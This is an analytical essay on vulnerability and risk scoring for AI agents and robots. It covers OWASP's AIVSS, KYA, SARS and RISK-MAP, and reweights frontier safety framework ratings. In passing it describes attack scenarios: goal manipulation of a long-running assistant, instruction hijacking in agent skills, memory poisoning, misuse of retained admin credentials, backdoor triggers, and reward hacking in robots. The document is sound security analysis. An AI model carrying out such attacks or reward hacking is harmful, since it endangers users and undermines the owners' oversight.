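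The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. It applies only to the part of the score that the agent factors add, so it has no effect when the factor sum is zero. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the owner has validated and can enforce consistently.

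OWASP sets the threat multiplier at 0.97 and the mitigation factor at 1.00 unless the assessor has better information. Both defaults are deliberately pessimistic. Many attacks on agents are plain text that needs no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, so real attacks may soon follow a demonstration. Safeguards on agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass, so the assessor has to show that they work before they count toward the score.

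The AIVSS score accounts for the deployment, the current threat and the owner's safeguards, so it is closer to a measure of risk than the CVSS base score. OWASP nevertheless calls its bands severity bands.

### The access-control example

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session because it manages its state badly. An attacker with an ordinary account can then get it to perform privileged actions. The CVSS base score is 8.7. Seven factors are scored 1, non-determinism and multi-agent interaction are scored 0.5 each, and self-modification is scored 0, so the factors sum to 8.0.

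$$(10 - 8.7)\times 0.80\times 0.97 = 1.01, \qquad 8.7 + 1.01 = 9.71$$

The published example scores 9.7 (Critical), with no credit for safeguards. Applying the other two mitigation values gives 9.71 × 0.83 = 8.1 (High) for partial mitigation and 9.71 × 0.67 = 6.5 (Medium) for strong mitigation. These two results and the other recalculations below follow from OWASP's formula but are not in its document.

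Both mitigated scores are lower than the flaw's CVSS score of 8.7. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but the mitigation factor can bring the final score below it.

OWASP says it stops at 0.67 because no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. But the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the part that came from CVSS. In this example, the agent factors added 1.0 point and strong mitigation takes away 3.2. The designers describe 0.67 as a provisional value set by consensus, and they plan to recalibrate it when organisations report how well safeguards work in practice.

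Until then, a finding with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, because the expression in brackets cannot exceed 10 and is multiplied by 0.67. The High band starts at 7.0, so no strongly mitigated finding can reach it, however severe the flaw. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out Critical. The table applies strong mitigation to all ten of OWASP's examples.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation (recalculated) |
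|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
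| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

The "critical systems" example is an agent that shuts down a city's water supply after malware feeds it false readings. With strong mitigation, it scores Medium, like the other nine examples. If the value for strong mitigation were 0.70, the orchestration example would reach 7.0 and count as High.

The ceiling could affect how much testing a system gets. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, and base the depth of the pre-release review on that class. A development team that persuades the assessor its safeguards are strong may therefore also get a lighter review, so someone outside the team should check the rating of those safeguards.

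### When the agent factors matter

The milder the technical flaw, the more the agent's design affects the score. Raising one factor by half a point adds $(10 - C)\times 0.05\times T$ to the score before mitigation. At the default threat multiplier, that is 0.03 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 and 0.38 points for one with a score of 2.1. Raising all ten factors from 0 to 1 moves the first flaw from 9.4 to 10.0 and the second from 2.1 to 9.8.

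This doesn't fit well with OWASP's description of agent capabilities as "force multipliers". A multiplier would add most to the most severe flaws, but here the addition shrinks as the flaw gets worse. Some of that is unavoidable on a scale that ends at 10, but the results are strange at the low end. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 6.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5, and 9.7 in an agent with the top rating on every factor. OWASP warns that patching a flaw without restricting the agent will not materially reduce the score when most of it comes from the agent factors. The formula does work this way, even though an attacker can't exploit a flaw that has been patched.

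The goal manipulation example has the largest score increase of the ten. An attacker gradually persuades a long-running assistant to change its goal, and the assistant starts to give inaccurate answers. It has no tools relevant to the attack. The score rises from 2.1 (Low) to 7.1 (High) because the factors add 63% of the gap between the base score and 10. If they instead raised the base score itself by 63%, the result would be 3.4, which is still Low.

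The base score in this example is also doubtful. The assessors marked user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but that CVSS metric only counts interaction by people other than the attacker. Without this mistake, the CVSS score would be higher and the uplift smaller.

The CVSS score has little effect on the AIVSS score when the agent is capable. With a factor sum of 8.0, a whole point of CVSS changes the AIVSS score by only 0.22 before mitigation, so two flaws with CVSS scores of 4.0 and 9.0 would get 8.7 and 9.8. The examples' ratings are also closer together under AIVSS, with seven Critical and three High, compared with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low under CVSS.

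OWASP tells teams to prioritize findings by their AIVSS ranking, because the agent factors can change the CVSS order. Only one pair changes places in OWASP's own examples. Cascading failures score lower than identity impersonation under CVSS (7.1 against 7.4) but higher under AIVSS (9.4 against 9.3). Both AIVSS scores are Critical, and OWASP says that findings in the same band should have the same priority. A team that followed this advice would give seven of the example findings the same top priority. The examples illustrate serious risks, so scores in a real list of findings would probably vary more.

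### Counting the same thing twice

For the CVSS part of the score, assessors must consider every system the agent can reach through its tools, delegated permissions and links to other agents. The Tools, Identity and Multi-agent factors then count much of that reach again. In the access-control example, the administrator credentials account for the high CVSS impact ratings and also give the agent a 1 for each of Tools, Persistence and Identity.

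Safeguards have the same problem, with larger effects, because the severity rating can depend on where the assessor enters a control. Suppose the owner of that agent requires a person to approve every action. If the assessor records this under Autonomy, the factor sum falls from 8.0 to 7.0 and the score falls from 9.7 to 9.6, which is still Critical. If the assessor records it as strong mitigation instead, the score is 6.5, which is Medium. Recording it in both places gives 6.4, also Medium.

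The examples are also inconsistent about what the factors describe. The factors usually describe the agent under attack, but in the impersonation example they describe the attacker's own agent, which uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive. Opacity should be about whether anyone can trace the agent's decisions, but the supply-chain example gets a 1 for opacity because the tampered library looks like the genuine one. Two assessors who learned the method from these examples could rate different things.

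### The ordinal caveat

OWASP says that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so assessors should not average them across findings. They should read the band and ignore the decimals. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent because they fall in the same band, but the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 matters because 7.2 falls in a higher band.

This is sensible advice about the results, and few schemes of this kind offer it. But the formula already treats the inputs in the way OWASP advises against treating the results. It places "partial" exactly halfway between "none" and "full", and gives a step on Opacity the same weight as a step on Tools. It then multiplies the sum by the difference between 10 and the CVSS score. OWASP gives no evidence about the size of any of these steps.

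Any value between 0 and 1 for "partial" would keep the three ratings in order, but values other than 0.5 would change some of the results. At 0.4, cascading failures would score 9.2 and identity impersonation 9.3, and the only change of rank in the ten examples would disappear. At 0.6, memory manipulation would rise from 8.9 to 9.0 and become Critical. At 0.3, goal manipulation would fall from 7.1 to 6.9 and become Medium. The other eight examples keep their bands at both 0.3 and 0.6, mostly because their scores are far from a cut-off.

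A single debatable rating can also change a finding's severity. The assistant in the goal manipulation example gets a 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Under the scoring table, agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get a 1, and agents that can change only their prompts or settings get a 0.5. With a 0.5, the score would be 6.7 and the finding would be Medium.

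Adding up the ratings also discards most of what the assessor found out, because 59,049 possible sets of ten ratings produce only 21 possible sums. For example, a rule-based bot that changes production systems on its own, has broad cloud permissions, switches roles and coordinates many other agents has a factor sum of 4 if its other ratings are zero. A research assistant with read-only tools and a person approving every action also has a sum of 4 if it plans from natural-language prompts, behaves unpredictably, keeps poor logs and has a long-term memory. Flaws with the same CVSS score would get the same AIVSS score in both systems, although only the bot can do damage by itself.

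OWASP partly remedies this by requiring all ten ratings behind a score, along with the CVSS vector, in its standard file format for reports, although the main text treats the ratings as optional supporting evidence. Readers need this information to decide what to do, because a score of 7.1 can come from a CVSS score of 2.1 and a factor sum of 6.5, or from a CVSS score of 6.8 and a factor sum of 1. In the first case, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or shortening its memory. In the second, most of the score comes from the flaw itself, so the obvious response is to fix it.

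### The survey behind the design

In December 2025, OWASP asked project contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. The average ratings covered only 31% of the possible range. In OWASP's view, this supports treating the risks as closely connected, and therefore using a weighted score with many factors instead of a simple ranked list.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because averages also bunch together when respondents disagree and their differences cancel out. The contributors ranked risks, not the ten agent factors, so the survey can't show that the formula includes the right factors or that they deserve equal weights. OWASP also averaged rankings, which seems inconsistent with its own warning about ordinal data.

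The contributors' ranking in the survey offers little support for the scores. They put access control violations first, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation, yet goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten examples. Cascading failures ranked near the bottom but score 9.4. The mismatch doesn't refute the formula, because each example is a single scenario and can't represent its whole category. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents had helped to build the framework.

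OWASP does not report testing whether two assessors would give the same finding the same score, or comparing scores with actual incidents. The disagreements over CVSS metrics carry over into the base score, and assessors must then make ten more judgements for each finding. The project team is drafting a companion method based on the SSVC decision tree.

### Two other scores for agents

KYA (Know Your Agents) is open-source software for checking and recording what agents do. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a risk score that starts from a sum modelled on AIVSS. The score adds up the values for an agent's capabilities but uses only the highest value for the sensitivity of the data the agent handles.

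One of Quadri's running examples is a group of agents that process loan applications at a bank and handle addresses, utility bills and Social Security numbers. Suppose Social Security numbers have the highest sensitivity rating. If an agent that already handles them also gets access to addresses, the data part of its score stays the same, but a new capability, such as the power to flag applications, can raise the capability part.

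The highest-value rule stops an agent with five kinds of harmless data from outscoring one with a single kind of very sensitive data. But it ignores combinations, even though a thief can do more with a name, a birth date and a Social Security number together than with the number alone. By contrast, adding up capabilities can let several minor ones outweigh a dangerous one.

KYA applies named multipliers to the score for particular pairs of characteristics. A multiplier can only raise the score, and together they can at most double it. Each has a fixed code, so an auditor can see which pairs raised the score. The software then caps the result at 100, which creates ties among the riskiest agents. A starting sum of 50 with a multiplier of 2 and a starting sum of 80 with a multiplier of 1.25 both give 100. Customers can only make the default weights stricter, so a company can't lower its agents'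 scores by changing them.

Quadri reports that KYA detected 89% of 1,200 attack attempts generated with two red-teaming tools, and that the software worked with four databases. Neither result shows that an agent scoring 80 is more dangerous than one scoring 60.

SARS scores agent skills with a weighted sum of five ratings, each from 0 to 3, which is simpler arithmetic than AIVSS or KYA uses. Its designers also considered double counting more carefully than OWASP did. According to *SkillVetBench*, data sensitivity and irreversible actions have the lower weight of 1.5 because they often correlate with CVSS's impact metrics. The other three dimensions have a weight of 2 because code scanners are least able to detect them.

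The designers also chose not to merge SARS with CVSS. They publish the two scores side by side, together with a separate verdict from the language model that does the rating, because a gap between the scores is useful information. Skills in their data exposure category average only 1.84 under CVSS but rate high on several SARS dimensions, because the danger lies in the instructions rather than the code. AIVSS would combine the two kinds of danger into one number.

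*SkillVetBench* scores an invented skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. The skill gets 3 for instruction hijacking, 2 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for spread of harm and 2 for chaining, which gives 19.5 / 2.7 = 7.2. *SkillVetBench* labels that score High. Under the cut-offs in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, 7.2 means Malicious, although nothing in the example suggests bad intent. The formula measures how much harm a skill could do, which is a poor guide to whether its author intended harm.

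To check the weights, the designers recomputed two profiles with equal weights and concluded that the ranking is stable. The average profile of skills that poison an agent's memory moved from 6.65 to 6.59, and a skill for controlling Windows stayed at 8.0. New weights have little effect on the first profile because its ratings are similar on all five dimensions, and on the second because its high and low ratings happen to balance. But equal weights do change the verdict for the skill discussed earlier, which has top ratings for instruction hijacking and data sensitivity and zeros elsewhere. Its score moves from 3.9 to 4.0, and its verdict changes from Benign to Suspicious.

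SARS comes with more test data than AIVSS or KYA, but most of it concerns the language model's verdict, which is the model's overall judgement of a skill. In a test on 100 labelled skills, the model flagged all 78 malicious ones and none of the 22 harmless ones. The SARS formula does not produce this verdict, so different weights would not have changed the result. The designers also ran skills in a sandbox to see what they did, but only those that both the model and an independent scanner had flagged, so a harmful skill that either one missed would not have been tested there.

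*SkillVetBench* reports detection rates from 35% to 95%, depending on which of four language models is used. The public leaderboard therefore records which model rated each skill, and its designers warn against comparing scores from different models.

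## RISK-MAP: one percentage for a humanoid robot

RISK-MAP gives a whole humanoid robot a single percentage, whereas AIVSS scores one weakness at a time. A higher percentage means better protection. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) introduced the method in *SoK*, a survey of research on humanoid security. They found 530 papers from 2015 to 2025, kept 89, and used those to list 39 attacks and 35 defences. They sorted the attacks and defences into seven layers, from the robot's hardware to its interactions with people.

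| Layer | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Installing malicious firmware on a controller that doesn't check signatures |
| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | Hiding a pedestrian from the robot's laser scanner |
| Data processing | 4 | 4 | Delaying the calculations that keep the robot balanced |
| Middleware (passes messages between components) | 4 | 4 | Sending fake commands to a component |
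| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | Planting a hidden trigger in the model that controls an arm |
| Application | 5 | 5 | Taking control through an interface that requires no login |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | Giving voice commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear |

Researchers demonstrated many of these attacks on cars, drones or industrial arms, and Surve and colleagues infer that humanoids with similar parts are vulnerable too. In one experiment, small disturbances to a four-legged robot's motion sensor readings made it fall in 87% of trials.

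How the list is divided affects the score, because each entry has its own weight. Two of the decision-making entries, on poisoned models and on tampered pretrained models, cite the same experiment with a robot arm. Merging them would give that danger less weight.

### From severity to a percentage

The first step gives each attack $i$ a severity, which is its likelihood $\lambda_i$ times its impact $\iota_i$:

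$$\omega_i = \lambda_i \times \iota_i$$

Likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1. Likelihood comes from known vulnerabilities, threat reports and expert judgement. Impact has six levels, including 0.4 for a loss of function, 0.8 for danger to people or property, and 1 for catastrophic failure. Because the two values are multiplied, an attack that endangers people counts as exactly twice as bad as an equally likely one that disables a function. Likelihood is also hard to estimate, because Surve and colleagues know of no major public attack on a humanoid and so have no record of how often such attacks happen.

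In the second step, the assessor decides whether each attack applies to the robot. $Z_i$ is 1 if the attack applies and 0 if it doesn't, and a value of 0 removes the attack from the calculation.

The third step rates the defences. The assessor asks how well defence $j$ can stop attack $i$ in principle ($\gamma_{ij}$) and how fully the robot implements that defence ($\mu_j$). Both ratings are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and their product is the effective coverage:

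$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \gamma_{ij} \times \mu_j$$

The fourth step combines all the defences against each attack, then averages the results across attacks, weighted by severity:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{35}(1 - \varepsilon_{ij}), \qquad \text{RISK-MAP} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i Z_i\,\omega_i\,\kappa_i}{\sum_i Z_i\,\omega_i}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot authenticates its internal messages. This is a strong defence against fake commands (0.75) but is only half implemented (0.5), so its effective coverage is 0.375. An intrusion detector that is moderately effective (0.5) and also half implemented has an effective coverage of 0.25. Together they cover $1 - 0.625 \times 0.75 = 0.53$ of the attack.

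This combination assumes that the defences work independently. If both run on the same computer, an attacker who takes it over may be able to switch off both. The formula also lets weak defences add up. Ten defences, each with limited effect (0.25) and minimal implementation (0.25), give coverage of 48%, almost as much as one moderately effective defence with full implementation.

### The three robots

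Surve and colleagues applied the method to Agility Robotics' warehouse robot Digit, the Chinese company Unitree's G1 EDU, and SoftBank's social robot Pepper. They worked from public datasheets, official documentation and a "standard deployment scenario".

| Robot | Score | Strongest layer | Main vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Decision-making | Reward hacking, interference with timing |
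| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Application | Unauthorised use of control interfaces, tampering while running, attacks on models |
| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Application | Replayed messages, denial of service, memory manipulation |

Reward hacking happens when a robot earns its training reward without doing its job. For example, a robot rewarded for staying active might spin beside its charging dock.

Digit's score of 79.5% is an average of estimated protection, with severe attacks counting for more. It doesn't mean that Digit would stop four attacks out of five. Surve and colleagues present the method in their abstract as a tool for comparing platforms, but they later warn that a less capable robot might score higher simply because it lacks some vulnerable components. They therefore advise against using the total as a definitive ranking of robots that do different things.

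### Two robots at 52%

They also warn that the total can "mask critical architectural weaknesses". An invented example with three attacks shows how.

| Attack severity | Coverage on robot A | Coverage on robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | **52%** | **52%** |

Robot A's score is $(0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.52$, and robot B's is $(0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.25)/1.5 = 0.52$. Robot A has little protection against the worst attack, but its complete protection against two minor ones raises its score to the same level as robot B's.

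*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) rates real four-legged robot products from 0 to 10 on five aspects of security and combines the ratings with equal weights. The survey concludes that the combined scores can also hide differences that matter in operation, and recommends looking at the separate ratings before deploying a robot.

The second step of RISK-MAP can also lower a robot's score when the robot becomes safer. Suppose both manufacturers remove the component that makes the most severe attack possible. Robot A's score rises from 52% to 100%, but robot B's score falls from 52% to 25% because robot B defended best against the attack that no longer applies. Robot B is still safer than before, and its total uncovered severity, the sum of $\omega_i(1-\kappa_i)$, has dropped from 0.72 to 0.45.

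### Layer scores

Surve and colleagues respond to the masking problem by publishing seven layer scores alongside the total. Each layer score uses the same formula but counts only that layer's defences and is scaled from 0 to 5. In the chart as first published, Digit scores 3.5 for decision-making and 0.6 for the physical layer. The other two robots score highest on the application layer, but neither gets above 2.4. None of the three gets above 0.7 on the physical layer.

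Layer scores can help an engineering team see where a robot has few useful defences. They are less helpful for finding attacks the robot is still vulnerable to, because each score measures how much a layer's defences help against all attacks, including those on other layers. Digit scores highest for decision-making, yet one of its main vulnerabilities is reward hacking, a decision-making attack. The G1 EDU scores highest on the application layer, but two of its main vulnerabilities, unauthorised use of control interfaces and runtime tampering, are application attacks.

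For the same reason, a low physical score is hard to interpret. If all 39 attacks applied and were equally severe, physical defences that completely stopped the five physical attacks and had no effect on the rest would score $5 \times 5/39 = 0.64$. Digit's 0.6 could come from good protection against physical attacks or from slight protection against many kinds of attack. Surve and colleagues may be right that the low scores on all three robots reflect a consistent weakness of the physical layer, but the scores alone aren't enough to show this.

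The two robots at 52% also get identical layer scores if all their defences belong to the same layer. Each would score 2.6 for that layer and 0 for the other six.

A measure of spread, like the one *AURA* reports beside its combined score for an agent's action, would distinguish robot A from robot B. The severity-weighted standard deviation of coverage is 0.39 for robot A and 0.22 for robot B. But a third robot with coverages of 0.87, 0 and 0 would also score 52%, with an even wider spread of 0.43, although it has the best protection of the three robots against the worst attack. The simplest solution is to list the uncovered severity of each attack. Robot A has 0.72 on the worst attack and 0 on the other two, while robot B has 0.27, 0.225 and 0.225.

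### Attacks that spread between layers

The total counts each attack separately, but an attacker can use one compromised layer to reach another. For example, false sensor readings can disrupt the software that estimates the robot's position and then the software that plans its movements. Surve and colleagues therefore calculate a second figure, the cascade residual risk, for attacks that pass through three layers.

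RISK-MAP first rates how easily trouble can pass from each layer to each other layer. It weights the robot's design at 0.6 and evidence from real systems at 0.4, then lowers the rating for defences that block the connection. For a path through three layers, it multiplies together the ratings of the two connections, the weight of the attack, and the share of protection missing at each layer.

One of Digit's worst paths, from data processing through decision-making to application, has a residual risk of 0.113. A path in Pepper, from sensing through data processing to decision-making, has a residual risk of 0.078. Digit's figure is higher even though its total score is twice Pepper's and the path runs through Digit's strongest layer. Comparing single paths can't establish that Digit is less secure overall, but it shows that a robot with a high average score can still have a path with serious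 risk.

### What the Monte Carlo analysis varied

The ranges beside the three totals come from a Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis. Surve and colleagues recalculated the totals 1,000 times, randomly varying attack likelihood, impact and defence effectiveness within 25% of their estimates. Because the weights and the defence estimates varied together and the paper gives only the combined range for each total, readers can't tell which of the two matters more. It is also unclear whether the implementation ratings varied, although they did in a similar analysis of the cascade figures.

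The ranges don't overlap, so the order of the three robots is stable under errors of this kind. Surve and colleagues conclude that the analysis "confirms the robustness" of their measurements. But random errors in many inputs mostly cancel out, so the ranges would probably be narrow even if the estimates were poor.

If a hypothetical robot faced 39 equally severe attacks, each covered at 0.5, its total would be 50%. Independent random errors of up to 25% in each coverage would give that total a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points. If the assessor had overestimated every coverage and the true values were all 25% lower, the total would fall to 37.5%. The paper specifies independent errors for the cascade analysis but doesn't specify whether the totals use them too. If they do, the published ranges leave out the effect of an assessor who is consistently too generous or too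 strict.

Evidence from documents can lead to consistent errors, because manufacturers may overstate a defence or not describe it at all. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* gives cautious ratings to robots with little public documentation and says that these may not reflect the robots' actual security. In RISK-MAP, a defence that the assessor records as absent has an implementation rating of 0. If the variation is a percentage of each rating, that 0 stays 0 in all 1,000 runs.

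A one-step mistake on the implementation scale can also be larger than the range tested, because moving from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the rating. The analysis doesn't test the choice of attacks, the decisions about which ones apply, or the assumption that defences work independently.

### Evidence from real robots

Surve and colleagues didn't attack any of the three robots, so they have no direct evidence that higher-scoring robots are harder to compromise. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) thinks the field is too young for this kind of framework. He points out that most of the 89 studies cover isolated weaknesses, such as blinded cameras or deceived laser scanners, rather than the compromise of whole robots in use. He finds the seven-layer model useful as vocabulary but wants it tested through investigations of actual robots. He doesn't discuss the scoring formula.

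Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in hands-on testing. His results still support the argument. He took a Unitree G1 apart, extracted its files and watched its network traffic. The robot protected its configuration with two layers of encryption, but the keys were fixed, so an attacker could decrypt the files offline. An assessor who had only the documentation could easily have given that encryption a high implementation rating.

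He also found that the robot regularly sent data about its state and surroundings to outside servers without telling the user. None of the 39 listed attacks closely matches this. The closest entries are about outsiders who get into the robot's cameras, microphones or network traffic, but the manufacturer designed this data collection.

There is little other evidence on the G1. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a page from the CIIRC research institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, cites the RISK-MAP case study but says direct public evidence comes mainly from two studies in 2025. It describes the risk as well documented, though nobody has replicated the findings at scale.

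*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent attacked a G1. The attacker's success rate was 79% on the unprotected robot and 14% with a defence product added. The product's developers appear to have run the test. These figures can't confirm or refute the G1 EDU's score of 48.9%, because they describe one attacker's results, whereas RISK-MAP estimates average protection against a long list of attacks. A proper check would run the same set of attacks on several robots and compare the results with scores the assessors had fixed beforehand.

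### Minimum levels for critical tasks

Research on robot performance offers a way to stop good results from hiding a serious failure. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a humanoid's joints match human abilities across a set of tasks. It recommends that buyers and certifiers set a minimum of 0.6 to 0.8 for each critical task before they calculate the average. A mobility aid that can't climb stairs would then fail even if it handles objects well.

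The same idea would work in RISK-MAP. If a buyer required coverage of at least 0.6 for every attack with a severity of 0.8 or more, robot A would fail and robot B would pass, despite their equal scores. The buyer would still have to justify both thresholds. The minimum coverage should also depend on where the robot works and what it does there, but RISK-MAP assigns each attack one severity for all robots and workplaces.

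Existing rules for robots are closer to requirements than to scores. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) found that the EU rules and standards relevant to its tests, including the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, mainly help assessors decide whether a robot conforms and are of little use for comparing robots. Some of the safety standards it considers apply to one kind of robot. For example, ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and IEC 63327 covers commercial floor cleaners and takes into account that they work around crowds. Neither the published responses to RISK-MAP nor these robot benchmarks set security levels for humanoids by task and environment.

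## How weights change AI security ratings

Combining several ratings into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each, and in AIVSS, SARS and RISK-MAP the weights rest largely on judgement. A sensitivity analysis tests how much the weights matter by recomputing the result with other plausible weights and checking whether the conclusion changes. This takes little effort if the designers publish the separate scores, but few do.

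### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. It scores each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria belong to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (which includes protecting a model against theft and misuse), and governance.

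The weights are nested percentages. For example, the criterion on covering the known risks makes up half of its group, the group makes up 40% of risk identification, and risk identification makes up 25% of the total. So the criterion counts for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5% of the total. Publishing the company's governance structure counts for only 0.4%.

In the revised 2026 version, the median company scores 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. The last column of the table shows the scores recalculated with equal weight for each of the 65 criteria.

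| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Published total | Equal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 34.5 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 30.2 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 25.2 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 19.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 18.8 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 19.9 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 | 18.0 |
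| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 13.8 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 | 16.2 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 9.3 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 8.6 |

Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by their own assessment of its importance. They discuss the subjectivity of the scores at some length, but they don't describe a test of other weights in their methodology or limitations sections. Anyone can run such a test because they published the scores. The results below were recalculated from their tables, mostly from the rounded dimension scores, so very small gaps mean little.

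### Four ways to test the weights

The simplest test changes one weight at a time. The analyst multiplies a weight $w_k$ by some factor $\beta$, such as 0.5 or 1.5, and then renormalises, which means rescaling the other weights so that the total is still one:

$$w_k' = \beta w_k, \qquad w_j' = w_j \times \frac{1-\beta w_k}{1-w_k} \quad \text{for every other } j$$

Halving the weight of governance from 25% to 12.5% raises the other three dimensions to 29.2% each. OpenAI then moves ahead of Anthropic, 33.0 to 31.8, and Meta, G42 and Google DeepMind score within half a point of one another. Some analysts instead divide all the weights by their new sum, which would give governance 14.3%, so a report needs to specify the method.

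A second test compares a few sets of weights that someone might defend. Weighting every criterion equally is an obvious choice, but it favors categories with more criteria. Governance, with 20 of the 65 criteria, would count for 31% of the total, while risk identification, with nine, would count for 14%. Under these weights, Microsoft, which scores 7% on risk identification, rises from sixth place to fourth. NVIDIA passes xAI, which scores well on identification but poorly on treatment. The other companies keep their order, the median stays at 18%, and the imaginary best company's score rises from 54% to 55%.

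Named weight sets cover only the possibilities that someone thought of, so the analyst can also draw thousands of random sets that each sum to one. The usual method is to draw a number from an exponential distribution for each component and divide each number by their sum, which makes all possible weightings equally likely. Doing the same with uniform random numbers favours weights close to equal. With four dimensions, the analyst can calculate exactly what share of possible weightings puts each company first. Anthropic comes first under about 57% of them and OpenAI under the other 43%. No other company can come first, because each of the other ten scores at or below Anthropic on every dimension, or at or below OpenAI on every dimension.

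Those percentages are not the probability that Anthropic has the better framework, because they count a weighting that puts 90% on one dimension as heavily as a moderate one, and few people would defend such an extreme weighting. Moderate weights don't guarantee that Anthropic leads, either. If every weight has to stay between 15% and 35%, OpenAI can still lead by two points.

The fourth method solves for the weight at which two systems swap places, as with the chatbot and the payment agent earlier. Let $d$ be the difference between two companies on one dimension, and $r$ the difference between their averages on the remaining dimensions. The totals are equal when

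$$w\,d + (1-w)\,r = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{r}{r-d}$$

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance but trails by an average of 3.33 points on the other three dimensions. It therefore overtakes OpenAI when governance's weight exceeds $3.33/(3.33+14)$, or 19%. G42 also beats OpenAI on governance, but only by three points, so governance would need a weight above 81% for G42 to overtake OpenAI. Repeating the calculation for every neighbouring pair shows that the published order of all twelve companies holds as long as governance has a weight between 19% and 30% and the other three dimensions share the rest equally.

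Changing the weights can change the order of the top companies, but it cannot raise any company's overall score to 50%. A weighted average never exceeds its highest component, and the highest score any company received on any of the four dimensions is Anthropic's 49% for governance. The low scores are therefore a much safer basis for judging whether the frameworks meet these criteria than Anthropic's one-point lead is for ranking the companies.

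### Measuring how far an order has moved

With thousands of weight sets, nobody can inspect each new ranking by eye. Analysts usually summarise the change with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau counts pairs. With $n$ systems and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

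Spearman's rho uses the distance $d_i$ that each system $i$ has moved:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose four systems rank A, B, C, D under one set of weights and B, A, C, D under another. There are six pairs, and only A and B have changed order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A and B have each moved one place, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. If B had dropped from second place to last, two pairs would have changed order, so tau would be 0.33 and rho would be 0.4. Rho is often higher than tau for the same rankings, so a tau of 0.9 and a rho of 0.9 don't indicate the same level of agreement.

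Neither measure accounts for where in the list a change happens. Swapping C and D gives the same 0.67 and 0.8 as swapping A and B, but a team with time to fix only one problem would care only about the swap of A and B. In the framework rating, weighting the criteria equally reverses three of the 66 pairs of companies, counting xAI and NVIDIA in the order listed although both have a published total of 16%. Tau is 0.91 and rho is 0.97, both close to full agreement, but Microsoft replaces Meta in the top four.

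### Why a weight is not the same as influence

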